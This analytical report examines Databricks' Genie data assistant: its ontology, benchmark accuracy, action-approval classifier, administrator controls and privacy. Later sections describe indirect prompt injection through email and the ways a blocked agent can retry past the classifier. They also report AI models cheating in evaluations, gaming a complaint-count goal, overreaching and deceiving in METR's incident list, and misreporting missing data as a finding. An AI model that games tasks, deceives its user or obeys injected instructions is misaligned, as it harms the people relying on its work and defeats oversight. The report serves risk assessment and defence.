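Databricks has said that much of what matters in a business exists only in people's heads. Software that learns from records can't learn this knowledge. If the bakery's sales director decides in conversation to stop counting cafés as customers, Genie will keep counting them until someone changes a query, a dashboard or a definition. A manager who hears about the decision can ask Genie One to remember it, but memories are private, so her colleagues will still get the old figure.

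Databricks' remedy is to have people write such things down in metric views and Pages, which take precedence over snippets Genie has learned by itself on the same subject. A metric view defines a measure, such as revenue or active customers, once for everyone. A Page explains a business concept in ordinary language. If the bakery's finance team put its definition of "active customer" into a metric view, Genie should answer 185, however many people use the sales dashboard.

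People can also certify the tables and dashboards they trust and mark outdated ones as deprecated. In a Genie Agent, a specialist can add written instructions and "trusted assets", Databricks' term for queries and functions whose logic the specialist has verified. When Genie uses a trusted asset, the answer comes from that verified logic instead of a query Genie has just written.

This is a good answer to the problem of popular mistakes, if somebody does the work. In June, Sundell and colleagues promised that Genie would solve the context problem "without asking your teams to hand-curate it". But Alase and Tomlinson, in *Operationalizing Genie Ontology in Your Data Stack*, give the companies that use Databricks a long list of things to curate. Companies should make sure that one customer doesn't have three different IDs, add descriptions to tables with names like "fct_rev_daily", and declare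 how the tables relate. They should also keep those declarations accurate, because the software doesn't enforce them. The list also includes metric views, Pages, certification, test questions and regular reviews.

Alase and Tomlinson reconcile the two positions by advising companies to model the "head" and let Genie infer the "tail". The head is the few definitions that must be right, such as revenue, and the tail is the many minor terms that nobody would get round to documenting. They say Genie works from the first day and improves as people add definitions, and they suggest starting with one department and one metric. The advice is sensible, but it means the automatic part of the ontology is least suited to the figures a company cares about most.

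People's definitions can be wrong too. According to Databricks' *Pages*, every user in a customer's account can publish, edit and delete Pages unless an administrator changes the settings, so an inexperienced salesperson could publish a definition of "active customer" that outranks everything Genie has learned. Only users with higher permissions can certify a Page. An audit log records who created or changed each Page, so a company can trace a mistake.

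Users can't edit a learned snippet directly. To correct one, they have to change the dashboard or query it came from, restrict access to that source, or write an official definition that overrides it.

### Other ways to supply context

Companies were trying to agree on what their terms mean long before Genie. The usual tool is a semantic layer, a set of official metrics and relationships that specialists build by hand and reports draw on. Databricks' metric views are one version. A semantic layer is easy to review because someone wrote every definition in it. But it is slow to build, goes out of date as the business changes, and doesn't help with terms nobody has defined.

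*The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents*, by Databricks' closest competitor, Snowflake, argues that a semantic model works best within one area of a business. Questions that cross several areas also need explicit information about how things relate, such as which records in the sales and support systems belong to the same customer. Snowflake would accept either a formal ontology or a simpler map, checked by people, of which tables can be combined. Genie infers much of the wider context, but Databricks advises establishing which records belong to the same customer before relying on the result.

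Companies that need formal proof can build a strict ontology instead. Thoughtworks describes OntoBricks, an experimental Databricks project in which specialists design an ontology or import an industry standard, such as one for finance or health care, and software draws inferences from it. Thoughtworks recommends using both learned and approved definitions but keeping them separate. Agents that make high-risk decisions would use a fixed, numbered version of the approved definitions, so a company could show months later which definition was in force. Thoughtworks is a consultancy that earns money from this kind of work, but its proposal would address most of Rossito Neto's complaint about unseen changes.

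The cheapest alternative is to search documents by similarity. Software converts the question and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. Leone, whom Atlan quotes from the magazine CIO, said that such methods "just pull back whatever looks similar to your question". For the bakery, a similarity search might well find all three definitions of "active customer", since they resemble one another, but it would have no basis for choosing among them and couldn't count the customers.

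Searching documents and messages works better for questions that no table can answer, such as why a supermarket was unhappy with its last delivery. Genie also does this, so it differs less from competitors' products than Databricks' marketing suggests. Genie also has to find relevant snippets before it can rank their authority, and similarity search would be an ordinary way to do that.

HFS Research, another analyst firm, advised companies to try Genie Ontology but measure its accuracy on their own data before trusting it. It also warned that a richer ontology makes a company more dependent on Databricks. A company that leaves could take its Pages with it, because Databricks provides a programming interface for reading them. Wang said there was no public way to export the ontology itself, so the company would probably have to leave the learned snippets behind. Agents from other suppliers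 can use the ontology through MCP, but only while the company remains a Databricks customer.

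## How often is Genie right?

Databricks' main accuracy figure for Genie is 84.5%, from a 28-question test it ran on its own product in June 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of the always-on version, and Databricks gave no accuracy figure in the summary of its November press release. The evidence therefore comes from earlier versions of Genie and from tests of similar AI systems, with scores ranging from about 10% to over 90%.

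### The 28-question benchmark

Databricks gave the same data-analysis questions to Genie and several general-purpose coding agents, which are built mainly for programmers but can also query data. Sundell and colleagues reported that Genie, working with Genie Ontology, answered 84.5% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 52.4% for the best coding agent and 25% for the worst. Genie was also about twice as fast as the best coding agent.

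The announcement included neither the questions nor the names of the rivals, so an outsider can't repeat the comparison. It also didn't describe what the rivals had to work with, and an agent that has to find the right table among thousands will do much worse without a good catalogue.

The percentages match 71, 44 and 21 correct answers out of 84, which would fit asking each of the 28 questions three times. Asking each question once could not have produced these percentages, since 23 correct answers would be 82.1% and 24 would be 85.7%. Databricks has not published the number of runs, so this is an inference. Repeating the questions would make sense, because agents often answer the same question differently when asked again.

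A test this small leaves a lot to chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Three runs of the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to treat the sample as 28 questions than as 84 separate runs. On that basis, Genie's true score on questions like these could be anywhere from about 71% to 98%, and the best rival's from about 34% to 71%. Genie's measured lead was 32 points. The true lead could be anywhere from about 9 to 55 points, so Genie was very likely ahead.

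The margins of error account only for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Databricks could also have picked questions that suit Genie, or improved Genie while looking at these same questions, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Five answers a day

An accuracy of 84.5% may be good enough for someone who asks an occasional question, but it is more of a problem when an assistant sends its user several findings a day. If Genie sent a manager five independent answers a day, the chance that all five were right would be 0.845⁵, or about 43%. Over a working week, about four of her 25 answers would be wrong.

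The 43% figure is very uncertain. All five answers would be right on 18% of days at the low end of Genie's accuracy range and on 90% at the high end.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If Genie picks the wrong definition of "active customer", every item that depends on it will be wrong on the same morning. The manager would then have more days without errors than the calculation suggests, but also some days with many. Many inbox items, such as a reminder that a buyer hasn't replied, may also be easier than the benchmark's questions.

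### Databricks' larger test

Databricks has published at least three other comparisons between a Genie product and coding agents. In March, when it launched Genie Code, its agent for data specialists, it reported a success rate of 77.1% against 32.1%, according to SMBtech's *Databricks Launches Genie Code To Bring Agentic AI To Data Engineering*. In May, Databricks' *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie* put Genie at over 90% and a leading coding agent at 32%. The largest test, with 401 tasks, is in Databricks' *Why A Frontier Data Agent Outperforms General Coding Agents*, which the company had published by September.

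| Date in 2026 | Product | Test | Genie product | Leading coding agent | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Genie Code | Data science tasks | 77.1% | 32.1% | 45.0 |
| May | Genie | Data-analysis tasks | Over 90% | 32% | Over 58 |
| June | Genie with Genie Ontology | 28 data-analysis questions | 84.5% | 52.4% | 32.1 |
| By September | Genie Code without Genie Ontology | 401 tasks from Databricks' own staff | 76.6% | 72.1% | 4.5 |

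The tests used different products and tasks, so the table doesn't prove that rivals are catching up. Still, the lead was by far the smallest in the biggest test. With 401 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance alone could explain the gap between Genie Code and the strongest rival.

Databricks had turned Genie Ontology off for that run because some customers didn't have it yet, and it expects the ontology to widen Genie's lead. That may well be right, but the 401 tasks also included writing and debugging code, which coding agents are good at, and this time the rivals had Databricks' own MCP tools. Any of these differences could explain much of the change since June.

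The other two coding agents scored about 56%, largely because they ran out of time. Databricks allowed 20 minutes per task and counted a timeout as a failure. That rule is fair when someone is waiting at a screen, but an agent working overnight could spend an hour on the same task without inconveniencing anyone.

### Tests by outsiders

Early in 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Rockfish Data, a company that generates artificial data for testing, tested Genie and other popular data agents on artificial records from an online shop, industrial sensors and a phone network (Maddi, Naval and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel*). The agents reached 73% on simple questions, such as totals and averages, but scored around 10% on questions about sequences of events or unusual incidents.

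The paper also shows six sample questions that the researchers put to Genie and three other agents. Genie got none of them right, one of the others got a single question right, and the other two got none. One question asked for the average time between a shopper viewing a product and adding it to the cart, and Genie's answer changed from run to run. Another asked how many phone cells lost service during an outage while the core of the network was also under load, and Genie failed to detect the outage.

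These questions are hard because a simple total won't answer them. To measure the time between viewing and adding, the software has to follow each shopper separately, match each addition to the right viewing, and decide how to handle a shopper who viewed the product four times. Maddi and colleagues chose the samples to show a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss, and Rockfish has an interest in finding one. The agents did well on more general questions. Maddi and colleagues tested a version of Genie older than Genie One.

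The result is still a concern for an always-on assistant, because much of what a manager would want to be told without asking is a sequence of events or an incident, such as customers cutting their orders within a month of a complaint.

DA-bench's *Databricks Genie* records 23 tests of the original Genie between December 2024 and October 2025. Scores averaged about 70% and ranged from 53.1% to 80.7%, and Genie produced between 5 and 19 hallucinations (invented content) in each test. It didn't improve steadily, scoring 76.2% on 16 September 2025 and 53.1% thirteen days later. Changes in the test could explain part of the drop, but Databricks also updates Genie continually, and any update can make some answers worse. A company that approved Genie after trying it in mid-September would have had little reason to test it again two weeks later.

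### How a test decides what is right

Most tests of this kind compare query results instead of wording. *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark built from a real enterprise's data, measures execution accuracy. Specialists write a reference query for each question, and the software runs both that query and the AI system's. The answer counts as correct if both queries return the same rows, in any order. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

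By this measure, a perfectly written query can count as wrong. If the bakery's reference answer uses the finance department's definition of an active customer, an agent that uses the sales department's definition gets no credit.

The reference answers in benchmarks are often wrong too. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in the annotations of two widely used benchmarks. It also notes that AI models may have seen public test questions during training. Top systems score 91.2% on Spider, an older benchmark with one tidy database per question, but that score is weak evidence of how well they would handle a company's real data.

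Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents and designed a more realistic test of 104 questions, each requiring data from at least two databases. The same book might be listed as "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in the other, or its publication date might appear only in the middle of a paragraph. The best of three leading agents got 57% right on the first attempt. The study did not include Genie, and AI companies have since released stronger models than the ones it used.

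About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or a faulty calculation, and few from choosing the wrong data. Choosing the right data was unusually easy in this test, because most of the datasets had only a handful of tables, whereas a large company may have hundreds of thousands. The result is therefore weak evidence against Databricks' argument that context is the main obstacle, but it suggests that an agent with perfect context would still make many mistakes.

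The researchers left out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single correct answer that software could check. Accuracy scores from such a benchmark therefore don't cover these questions, even though managers are especially likely to want help with them.

Some tests avoid this problem by having another AI model judge the answers. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark of 100 data-engineering tasks, found that AI judges were unstable and made large errors, so it used fixed rules instead. The best of its 16 agents scored 74.9. Databricks used what it called an independent judge in its 401-task test to decide whether each answer was "correct and useful", but didn't specify whether the judge was a person or a model. If it was a model, a lead of 4.5 points could partly reflect the judge's preferences.

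### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. In an October round, it gave six AI models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would have meant that it could safely hand the task over to AI.

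The two leading models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, called this a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work from a person. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, including data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because the best model usually made an acceptable one on the first try.

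In November Epoch tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

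Epoch did not test Genie, and the research its staff do is unlike managing a bakery's sales. But Genie relies on models from the same companies. Databricks says Genie can use a different model for each step, such as planning, searching and writing code. Genie's ordinary job, answering a defined question about data, is therefore close to what these models do best. Deciding which three of the day's two hundred changes a manager should hear about is much closer to picking out key findings, which the models struggled to do. We can't assume that Genie's 84.5% on answering questions also applies to choosing which changes to report.

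The models' preference for their own work also matters because Genie's Inspect feature sometimes chooses between two queries that Genie wrote.

A newer benchmark is closer to what Databricks is promising. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine software systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. An agent works a nine-hour day, and new tasks can arrive at any time. It passes only if it does everything required and nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%). The runner-up passed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

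The best result is impressive because a single mistake in nine hours counted as failure. The spread in results suggests that an always-on assistant's reliability depends heavily on its model. Databricks chooses models partly for cost and speed, so a customer can't assume that every step uses the strongest one.

### Errors in answers nobody asked for

People who ask a question usually have a rough idea of the answer. If the bakery's sales manager asks how many active customers she has and Genie replies 1,400, she will know something is wrong. If Genie tells her one morning, unprompted, that hotels are taking 12% longer to reorder than they did in spring, she has probably never thought about how long they take, and 12% sounds as plausible as 2% or 20%.

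A question also gives her something to compare the answer with. If she asked about this quarter and got a chart of last quarter, she can see the mistake. When Genie raises the matter itself, it also chooses the question, and she may not notice that it looked at the wrong period or left out half the hotels. Genie then has no user's question to guide its work either. Databricks has acknowledged that even a data agent answering a user's question has only that question to go on, with no expected answer to check its result against.

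Wrong figures are also more likely than correct ones to look like news. Suppose Genie calculates 1,000 figures a week for the bakery and gets 990 right. Ten of the correct figures show a big change that the manager should hear about. Five of the ten wrong figures are only slightly off and go unnoticed, but the other five appear to show a large rise or fall. Genie then reports 15 surprises, and a third of them are false, even though 99% of its figures are right.

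In one example Epoch found, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. If one depot's orders failed to load overnight, an assistant at the bakery could make the same mistake and report that sales in the region had fallen sharply.

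The newest models probably make fewer crude mistakes. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weak points were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. But subtler errors are harder for an office worker to recognise when she reads her inbox, and a long run of good answers gives her less reason to check.

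Running the same analysis several times catches some errors. In what Databricks calls "parallel thinking", Genie makes several attempts at a question and combines what they find. If three attempts were each right 84.5% of the time and erred independently, at least two would be right about 94% of the time. The gain disappears if all three make the same mistake, and using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a blog post by a company that sells AI testing, reports that when two models from different labs failed the same task, they had at least one error in common 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%.

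### What users can check

Genie shows the query behind an answer, and its longer reports link each conclusion to the SQL it used. This mostly helps people who can read SQL, but Genie is meant for people who can't and would otherwise have to ask an analyst. The manager can read the plain-language definition that Genie cites, but she would still have to ask an analyst whether the query applied it correctly.

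Even an analyst who reads Genie's SQL can't always tell from it whether Genie's explanation is right. *Introducing Genie Agent Mode* (Sun) gives the example of a company that wants to know why customers' support cases keep being reopened. Genie finds 76 reopened cases in December, 27 of them about software bugs, and names a rise in bug cases as a main contributor. An analyst can use the SQL to confirm both counts, but not to establish that bugs caused the increase in reopened cases, because the support team might have started closing cases too early.

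Permissions can cause a different kind of misunderstanding. Databricks says a Genie Agent returns an empty response when a user asks about data she isn't allowed to see. If she asked about complaints, she could take this to mean there were none. If a company lets a regional manager see only her region's rows in a sales table, the "total sales" Genie gives her will cover only that region. Genie's query would be correct in both cases, so reading it might not reveal the problem.

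Companies can also test Genie themselves. A specialist writes a set of questions for a Genie Agent and the correct SQL for each, and Databricks' software scores the agent against them. A person has to mark any question that lacks this SQL. Databricks recommends including several phrasings of each question, since employees won't all ask the same way. Genie doesn't learn from these test questions, so they remain a fair check after an update. Given the swings DA-bench recorded, it would make sense to run them every week or two.

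This only works for questions somebody has thought of in advance, so it can't measure how well the always-on Genie notices things. Maddi and colleagues' method would suit that better. They planted incidents in artificial data, so they knew what an agent should find. They also warned that on data without any incidents, an agent that always reports "no spikes" would get a perfect score. The bakery could copy last month's orders, halve those of ten customers and count how many of the ten turn up in the priority inbox. It should also run Genie on the unaltered copy to see how many extra alarms it raises.

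## What can Genie do without asking?

By late November 2026, Genie One could post in Slack, update tickets, create documents, run code and email colleagues. Its user can approve each action or let an AI classifier decide. Databricks has not documented what the always-on version may do without asking, so the rules for Genie One and for Genie Code, the agent for data specialists, are the best available guide. A wrong message to the bakery's production team could do more harm than a wrong figure in one manager's inbox, because it could leave a supermarket short of bread.

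### What Genie can change

Databricks gives Genie One's chat read-only access to a customer's own data, so Genie makes its changes mostly in other applications. Databricks added the necessary abilities one at a time:

| Date in 2026 | New ability | Stage and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | Making changes in outside applications through MCP | Beta at launch; limited by the user's own rights in each application |
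| 3 September | Searching the public web when Genie finds it useful | Beta; an administrator must turn it on |
| 24 September | Automatic approval of actions | Lasts for the rest of one chat |
| 9 October | Running code in an isolated sandbox | Beta; limited by the user's own permissions |
| 12 November | Emailing colleagues from scheduled tasks | In use; only people in the same organisation |
| 20 November | Using outside tools from a Genie Agent | Generally available, after a beta from 8 October |

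How much Genie can change depends on the application. According to Databricks' *Connect Genie One to external applications with MCP*, Genie can draft an email in Gmail or Outlook but cannot send it. In Google Drive, it can create documents, spreadsheets and slides, but can edit only text documents that it created. It can also add calendar events and update Jira tickets. In Slack, it can post a message directly to a channel, but the connector cannot edit or delete the message afterwards. A company can register its own MCP services, which may offer actions that Databricks' connectors lack.

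Scheduled tasks have their own email tool, which doesn't have the same restriction. The manager could schedule a weekly check on supermarket orders and have Genie email the results to the production manager before she has read them herself. Databricks added send conditions to this tool on 11 June, so she should also be able to ask for an email only when orders fall. That would make a scheduled task a reasonable substitute for an alert, although Databricks still says in its general description that Genie sends an email whenever a task runs.

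The sandbox is a closed-off environment for running code. If Genie writes a faulty program to forecast bread sales, the program can crash without disturbing anything else. Databricks offers the sandbox for advanced analyses and for building spreadsheets and presentations. Code in the sandbox still runs with the permissions of the person who asked, so code run for a finance director can read the payroll table.

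### One message, from request to Slack

Suppose the sales manager asks Genie One to find out how much a supermarket has cut its order and to tell the production team in Slack.

1. Before Genie can use Slack, the bakery's Slack administrator may have to approve the Databricks app. The manager then signs in and consents to a list of permissions, which sets the most that Genie can attempt on her behalf.
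2. Genie queries the orders table and calculates that the supermarket now takes 300 fewer loaves a day. She can send it a correction while it works.
3. Genie prepares the message and asks for her approval. If she has switched on automatic approval, the classifier decides instead.
4. Unity Gateway checks that she may use the Slack connector, applies any rules that the company's administrators have set, and logs the call.
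5. Slack posts the message.

A person, a classifier or a gateway rule can therefore stop the message. The gateway checks permissions and policies, and the classifier compares the action with the request. Only the manager is likely to notice that 300 is the wrong number, and with automatic approval she may not see the number until the production team does.

*Navigate Genie Code* gives Databricks' fullest account of approval. A Genie Code user can approve a single action, allow one tool for the rest of the chat, allow it in every chat, or let the classifier decide. New users start with the classifier on. Databricks' short note about Genie One describes the classifier in almost the same words, so the two products probably work alike, though the note doesn't give Genie One's default.

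### What the classifier checks

Genie Code uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to approve and those to block. It approves any action the request needs, as long as the action affects things the user owns or has mentioned. This covers read-only queries and changes to the user's own files and tables.

It blocks actions that go further than the request, such as deleting a table the user never mentioned. It also blocks changes to permissions and passwords, and calls that send data to third parties. But it does not block an action just because the action is destructive, so Genie Code will delete a particular table if the user tells it to.

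This makes the classifier good at catching overreach. If the bakery's manager asked for a summary of open complaints and Genie tried to close them, the classifier would easily detect the mismatch. A vague request such as "Sort out the old complaints" is harder because it could mean labelling, closing or deleting them, and the classifier has to predict which of these she would accept.

When an action is blocked, Genie Code receives the reason and can try again, for instance with a narrower action. This saves the user an interruption, but it also gives a bad action more than one chance to get through. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of the actions it should stop, and an agent makes three attempts at something its user wouldn't want. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single attempt.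 The real figure is probably lower because similar attempts tend to get the same verdict, and most second attempts are presumably harmless.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar classifier, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Automatic approval is therefore convenient, but these figures don't measure how often it is right, since a classifier that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

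Databricks calls automatic approval "a productivity feature, not a security boundary". It warns that the classifier may approve unsafe actions or block safe ones, and advises customers to keep automatic approval off around production data (the live records a business runs on), sensitive workspaces and shared resources. Among its competitors, Snowflake's *Permission modes* uses nearly the same phrase about its own classifier, and OpenAI warns that its automatic reviewer can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations.

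A manager who must click "Allow" forty times a day will soon stop reading the requests. For routine actions, a classifier that checks every one may well be safer than her approval. A person should still decide on the few actions that could do real damage, and she will pay more attention if she gets only two requests a day.

Users don't have that choice for unattended work, at least in Genie Code. Databricks' *Genie Code scheduled tasks* states that they cannot turn automatic approval off for a scheduled run. They also cannot turn it off when Genie Code runs as one step of a larger automated job. For such jobs, Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs* advises customers to choose carefully which production data and shared resources the prompt can reach. Together with the advice to keep automatic approval off around such data, this means customers shouldn't give an unattended agent access to it.

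That is hard to arrange in an office, because a scheduled run has the permissions of whoever created it. If the bakery's finance director schedules a trivial weekly summary, the run can access everything the director can. Databricks doesn't mention approval in its description of Genie One's scheduled tasks, but nobody is there to click "Allow" while those run either.

### When nobody made the request

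The classifier judges whether each action is in scope by comparing it with a request. In a chat, the request is what the user has just typed, and in a scheduled Genie Code run, it is the saved prompt. An always-on agent that detects a cancelled order on its own has neither. Databricks has not explained how the classifier would judge scope in that case.

Databricks could use a standing instruction, such as "look after my supermarket customers", to give the classifier something to check actions against. But the check can rule out less as the instruction gets broader, and almost anything might count as looking after a customer, including offering a discount.

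The classifier could instead compare each action with a plan that Genie wrote when it noticed the problem. This would catch Genie departing from its plan, but it wouldn't catch a bad plan. If Genie planned to respond to a smaller order by cancelling the next flour delivery, the classifier would classify the cancellation as within scope.

The safest design would let Genie read and draft freely but change nothing until its user accepts a proposal. Databricks may well have chosen this design for important actions. Genie ZeroOps, its background agent for data pipelines, already requires approval before it applies a fix to a live system, and the company's November press release describes an assistant that "proactively brings decisions to people". But Databricks also calls the assistant autonomous in that release, which suggests that Genie takes some steps without asking. A company considering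 Genie should ask which steps those are.

### What administrators can restrict

Administrators can use Unity Gateway to set fixed rules, which are firmer than a classifier because they give the same result every time. They decide who may use each connector and which of its tools are available. They can also attach service policies, a beta feature that can block sensitive data or require approval for a particular action.

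In Databricks' *Tutorial* on controlling access to GitHub, where programmers store code, an administrator attaches a policy that rejects every tool that makes changes, so an agent can read the code but not alter it. A custom policy can instead allow some changes and block the destructive ones. The bakery could similarly let Genie search its Slack channels but require approval for every message. A scheduled task that needed approval at six in the morning would presumably have to wait or fail.

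Databricks says the gateway does not cover the Glean connector or older MCP connections that a company has not registered as MCP services. The Glean connector only searches, so it can't change anything, but an older connection might be able to. Outside software also bypasses the gateway when it queries a Genie Agent through the agent's own MCP server, according to Databricks, although the permissions on the agent and its data still apply. An administrator who wants the gateway's rules to cover everything would have to find and replace the old connections first.

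Customers have less control over the models inside Genie itself. According to Databricks' *Partner-powered AI features*, Genie One uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic that run on Databricks' platform. One setting turns such outside models on or off, so a bakery that trusted one company's models more than the other's could not use it to choose between them. Genie One's chat does not work with these models turned off. Databricks is also removing the setting, after which customers will have to ask their account team to change it.

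### Instructions hidden in what Genie reads

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it processes as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Someone outside the company can exploit this by putting instructions for the assistant in an email or a shared document, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

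No model seems to be immune. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models in this way. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that "no model came out clean". Most attempts may still have failed, and newer models may resist better, but an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work.

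The damage depends on what the agent can reach. In its advice on the problem, Databricks uses the "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline from Meta. Under this rule, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- it can read untrusted material
- it has access to sensitive data or systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

Under Databricks' own guideline, a person should supervise any agent that has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted text and can take actions. Databricks says customers should assume that agents on its platform have access to sensitive data, because companies put their most valuable data there. A Genie One user who connects both Gmail and Slack adds the other two properties, since Gmail lets in text from strangers and Slack gives Genie a way to act. Genie should then be supervised. Adversa AI's *Databricks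 Genie Agent Security Risks* reaches a similar conclusion about Genie's mix of untrusted text, private data and outside communication. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding risks, but Databricks' guideline supports its conclusion.

An always-on assistant would be more exposed to attack than Genie One is now. A hostile email in a connected account does nothing until a question or a scheduled task leads Genie to open it. An assistant that checks new mail on its own might read it within minutes, while its user is away.

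Several of Genie's limits would reduce the harm. Genie can't send mail from Gmail or Outlook, its scheduled tasks send email only within the organisation, and in Genie Code the classifier blocks calls that send data to third parties. These limits apply to what Genie does rather than what it reads. Snowflake has a separate feature that looks for hidden instructions in the material its agent receives. Snowflake recommends that customers turn it on for sensitive work, because automatic approval does not include it.

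Databricks says it tested its AI features with thousands of simulated conversations. It lists protection against harmful content, insecure code, copyright problems and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). It also relies on the safety measures in Anthropic's models and on a content filter for models it reaches through Microsoft's cloud. These are sensible precautions, but the list doesn't include protection against instructions hidden in a document, which are a more serious danger for an assistant that reads its user's mail.

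In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a real example of this danger, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could have extracted a company's internal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

### Acting on a wrong answer

Genie can also do harm without an attacker if it acts on a wrong figure. Suppose part of the supermarket's order fails to load overnight, and Genie treats the missing data as a cut of 300 loaves and tells the production team to bake less. The classifier and the gateway would both let the message through, because it is what the manager asked for, she has permission to post it, and it contains nothing sensitive.

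At the accuracy measured in Sundell and colleagues' benchmark, about three in 20 such actions would be based on a wrong answer. However, many actions depend on something simpler, such as the date of a meeting.

Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. Databricks lets customers insert Genie Code's final response into the prompt of another Genie Code task in an automated job. A wrong figure in the first response then becomes part of the second agent's instructions. The classifier compares the second agent's actions with those instructions, so it doesn't check whether the figure is right.

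The harm a mistake does depends mainly on how easily someone can undo it. The manager can discard a bad Gmail draft in a few seconds, but a bad Slack message may already have changed the night's baking by the time she sees it. It makes sense to let Genie act alone where mistakes are easy to reverse, and to require approval where they aren't, however accurate it has been so far.

### Gaming the task

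An agent can also follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. If the manager tells Genie to get the number of open complaints below ten, it could close complaints without resolving them. Closing complaints is within the scope of her request, so the classifier would probably approve it. She would see the number fall and might not learn why until a customer rang.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found AI models cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI points out that a model that pursues a goal by unauthorised means may also cause harm in real use.

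How often Genie would do this is unknown. Databricks names the companies whose models Genie One uses but not the versions, so a customer can't simply look up how those models behaved in tests.

Even a low rate of cheating would add up. If Genie handled 25 jobs a week for a manager and cheated on 1% of them, it would cheat about once a month. At 4%, it would cheat about once a week. Cheating is probably rarer in a bakery's office than in tests, because people who test for it usually choose tasks that allow and encourage it. An agent that only has to list tomorrow's meetings, for example, has few shortcuts to take.

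### Incidents and the records they leave

Nobody appears to have publicly reported Genie taking a harmful action by itself. Adversa AI cites a flaw in the wider Databricks platform that gave unauthorised access to internal configuration data, but that was an ordinary software vulnerability, not an agent misbehaving. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because Genie One has been able to make changes in outside applications only since August, and companies rarely publicise their own mishaps.

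There is more evidence about AI agents in general. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents did things they shouldn't have. Twenty-five cases involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. Eighteen of the listed incidents come from METR's own evaluations, so the collection doesn't show how often such incidents happen in offices.

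METR also found that none of the agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Genie provides some of the records needed for this. Unity Gateway logs the calls that pass through it, and each run of a scheduled task leaves a chat thread that the task's owner can read. Since 5 November, administrators have also been able to turn on a beta feature that exports a detailed trace of Genie One's work to a table. By default only the table's owner can query it, so a company that wants to catch a misbehaving agent has to assign someone to review the traces.

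## Who can see what Genie learns about an employee?

Genie One hides an employee's chats and memories from her colleagues by default, but her employer can access the chats. Since 5 November 2026, administrators have been able to turn on a beta feature that copies employees' questions and Genie's answers into a table the company owns. Databricks has not documented who besides the user can open the always-on version's priority inbox, so the evidence here again comes from Genie One.

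### What colleagues and managers can see

According to Databricks, an employee can keep a chat private ("Only me") or share a read-only link with anyone in the company's account. She can't limit sharing to a smaller group, such as one team. Files she uploads to a chat stay private, even from colleagues, and Genie keeps them until she removes them or deletes the conversation.

Genie treats her boss like any other user, with his own permissions, which Unity Catalog checks whenever he asks a question. It first checks whether he may read the table. A row filter may then hide some of the rows, and a column mask may hide or alter some of the values. If the bakery masks the salary column for everyone outside the personnel department, Genie can tell the sales director how many people work for him but not what they earn.

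Sharing a Genie Agent doesn't bypass these checks. Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces* warns that a colleague who lacks permission for the underlying tables gets no results, even if the share succeeded.

Genie uses each employee's own login for connected applications. Databricks does not share these logins between users, so the director can't use Genie to search the sales manager's Gmail or a private Slack channel he hasn't joined. For sources that an administrator has indexed for everyone, Sundell and colleagues say that Genie enforces the source's own access rules. Databricks says these sources can include Workday, a personnel system, so it is important that the rules are correct.

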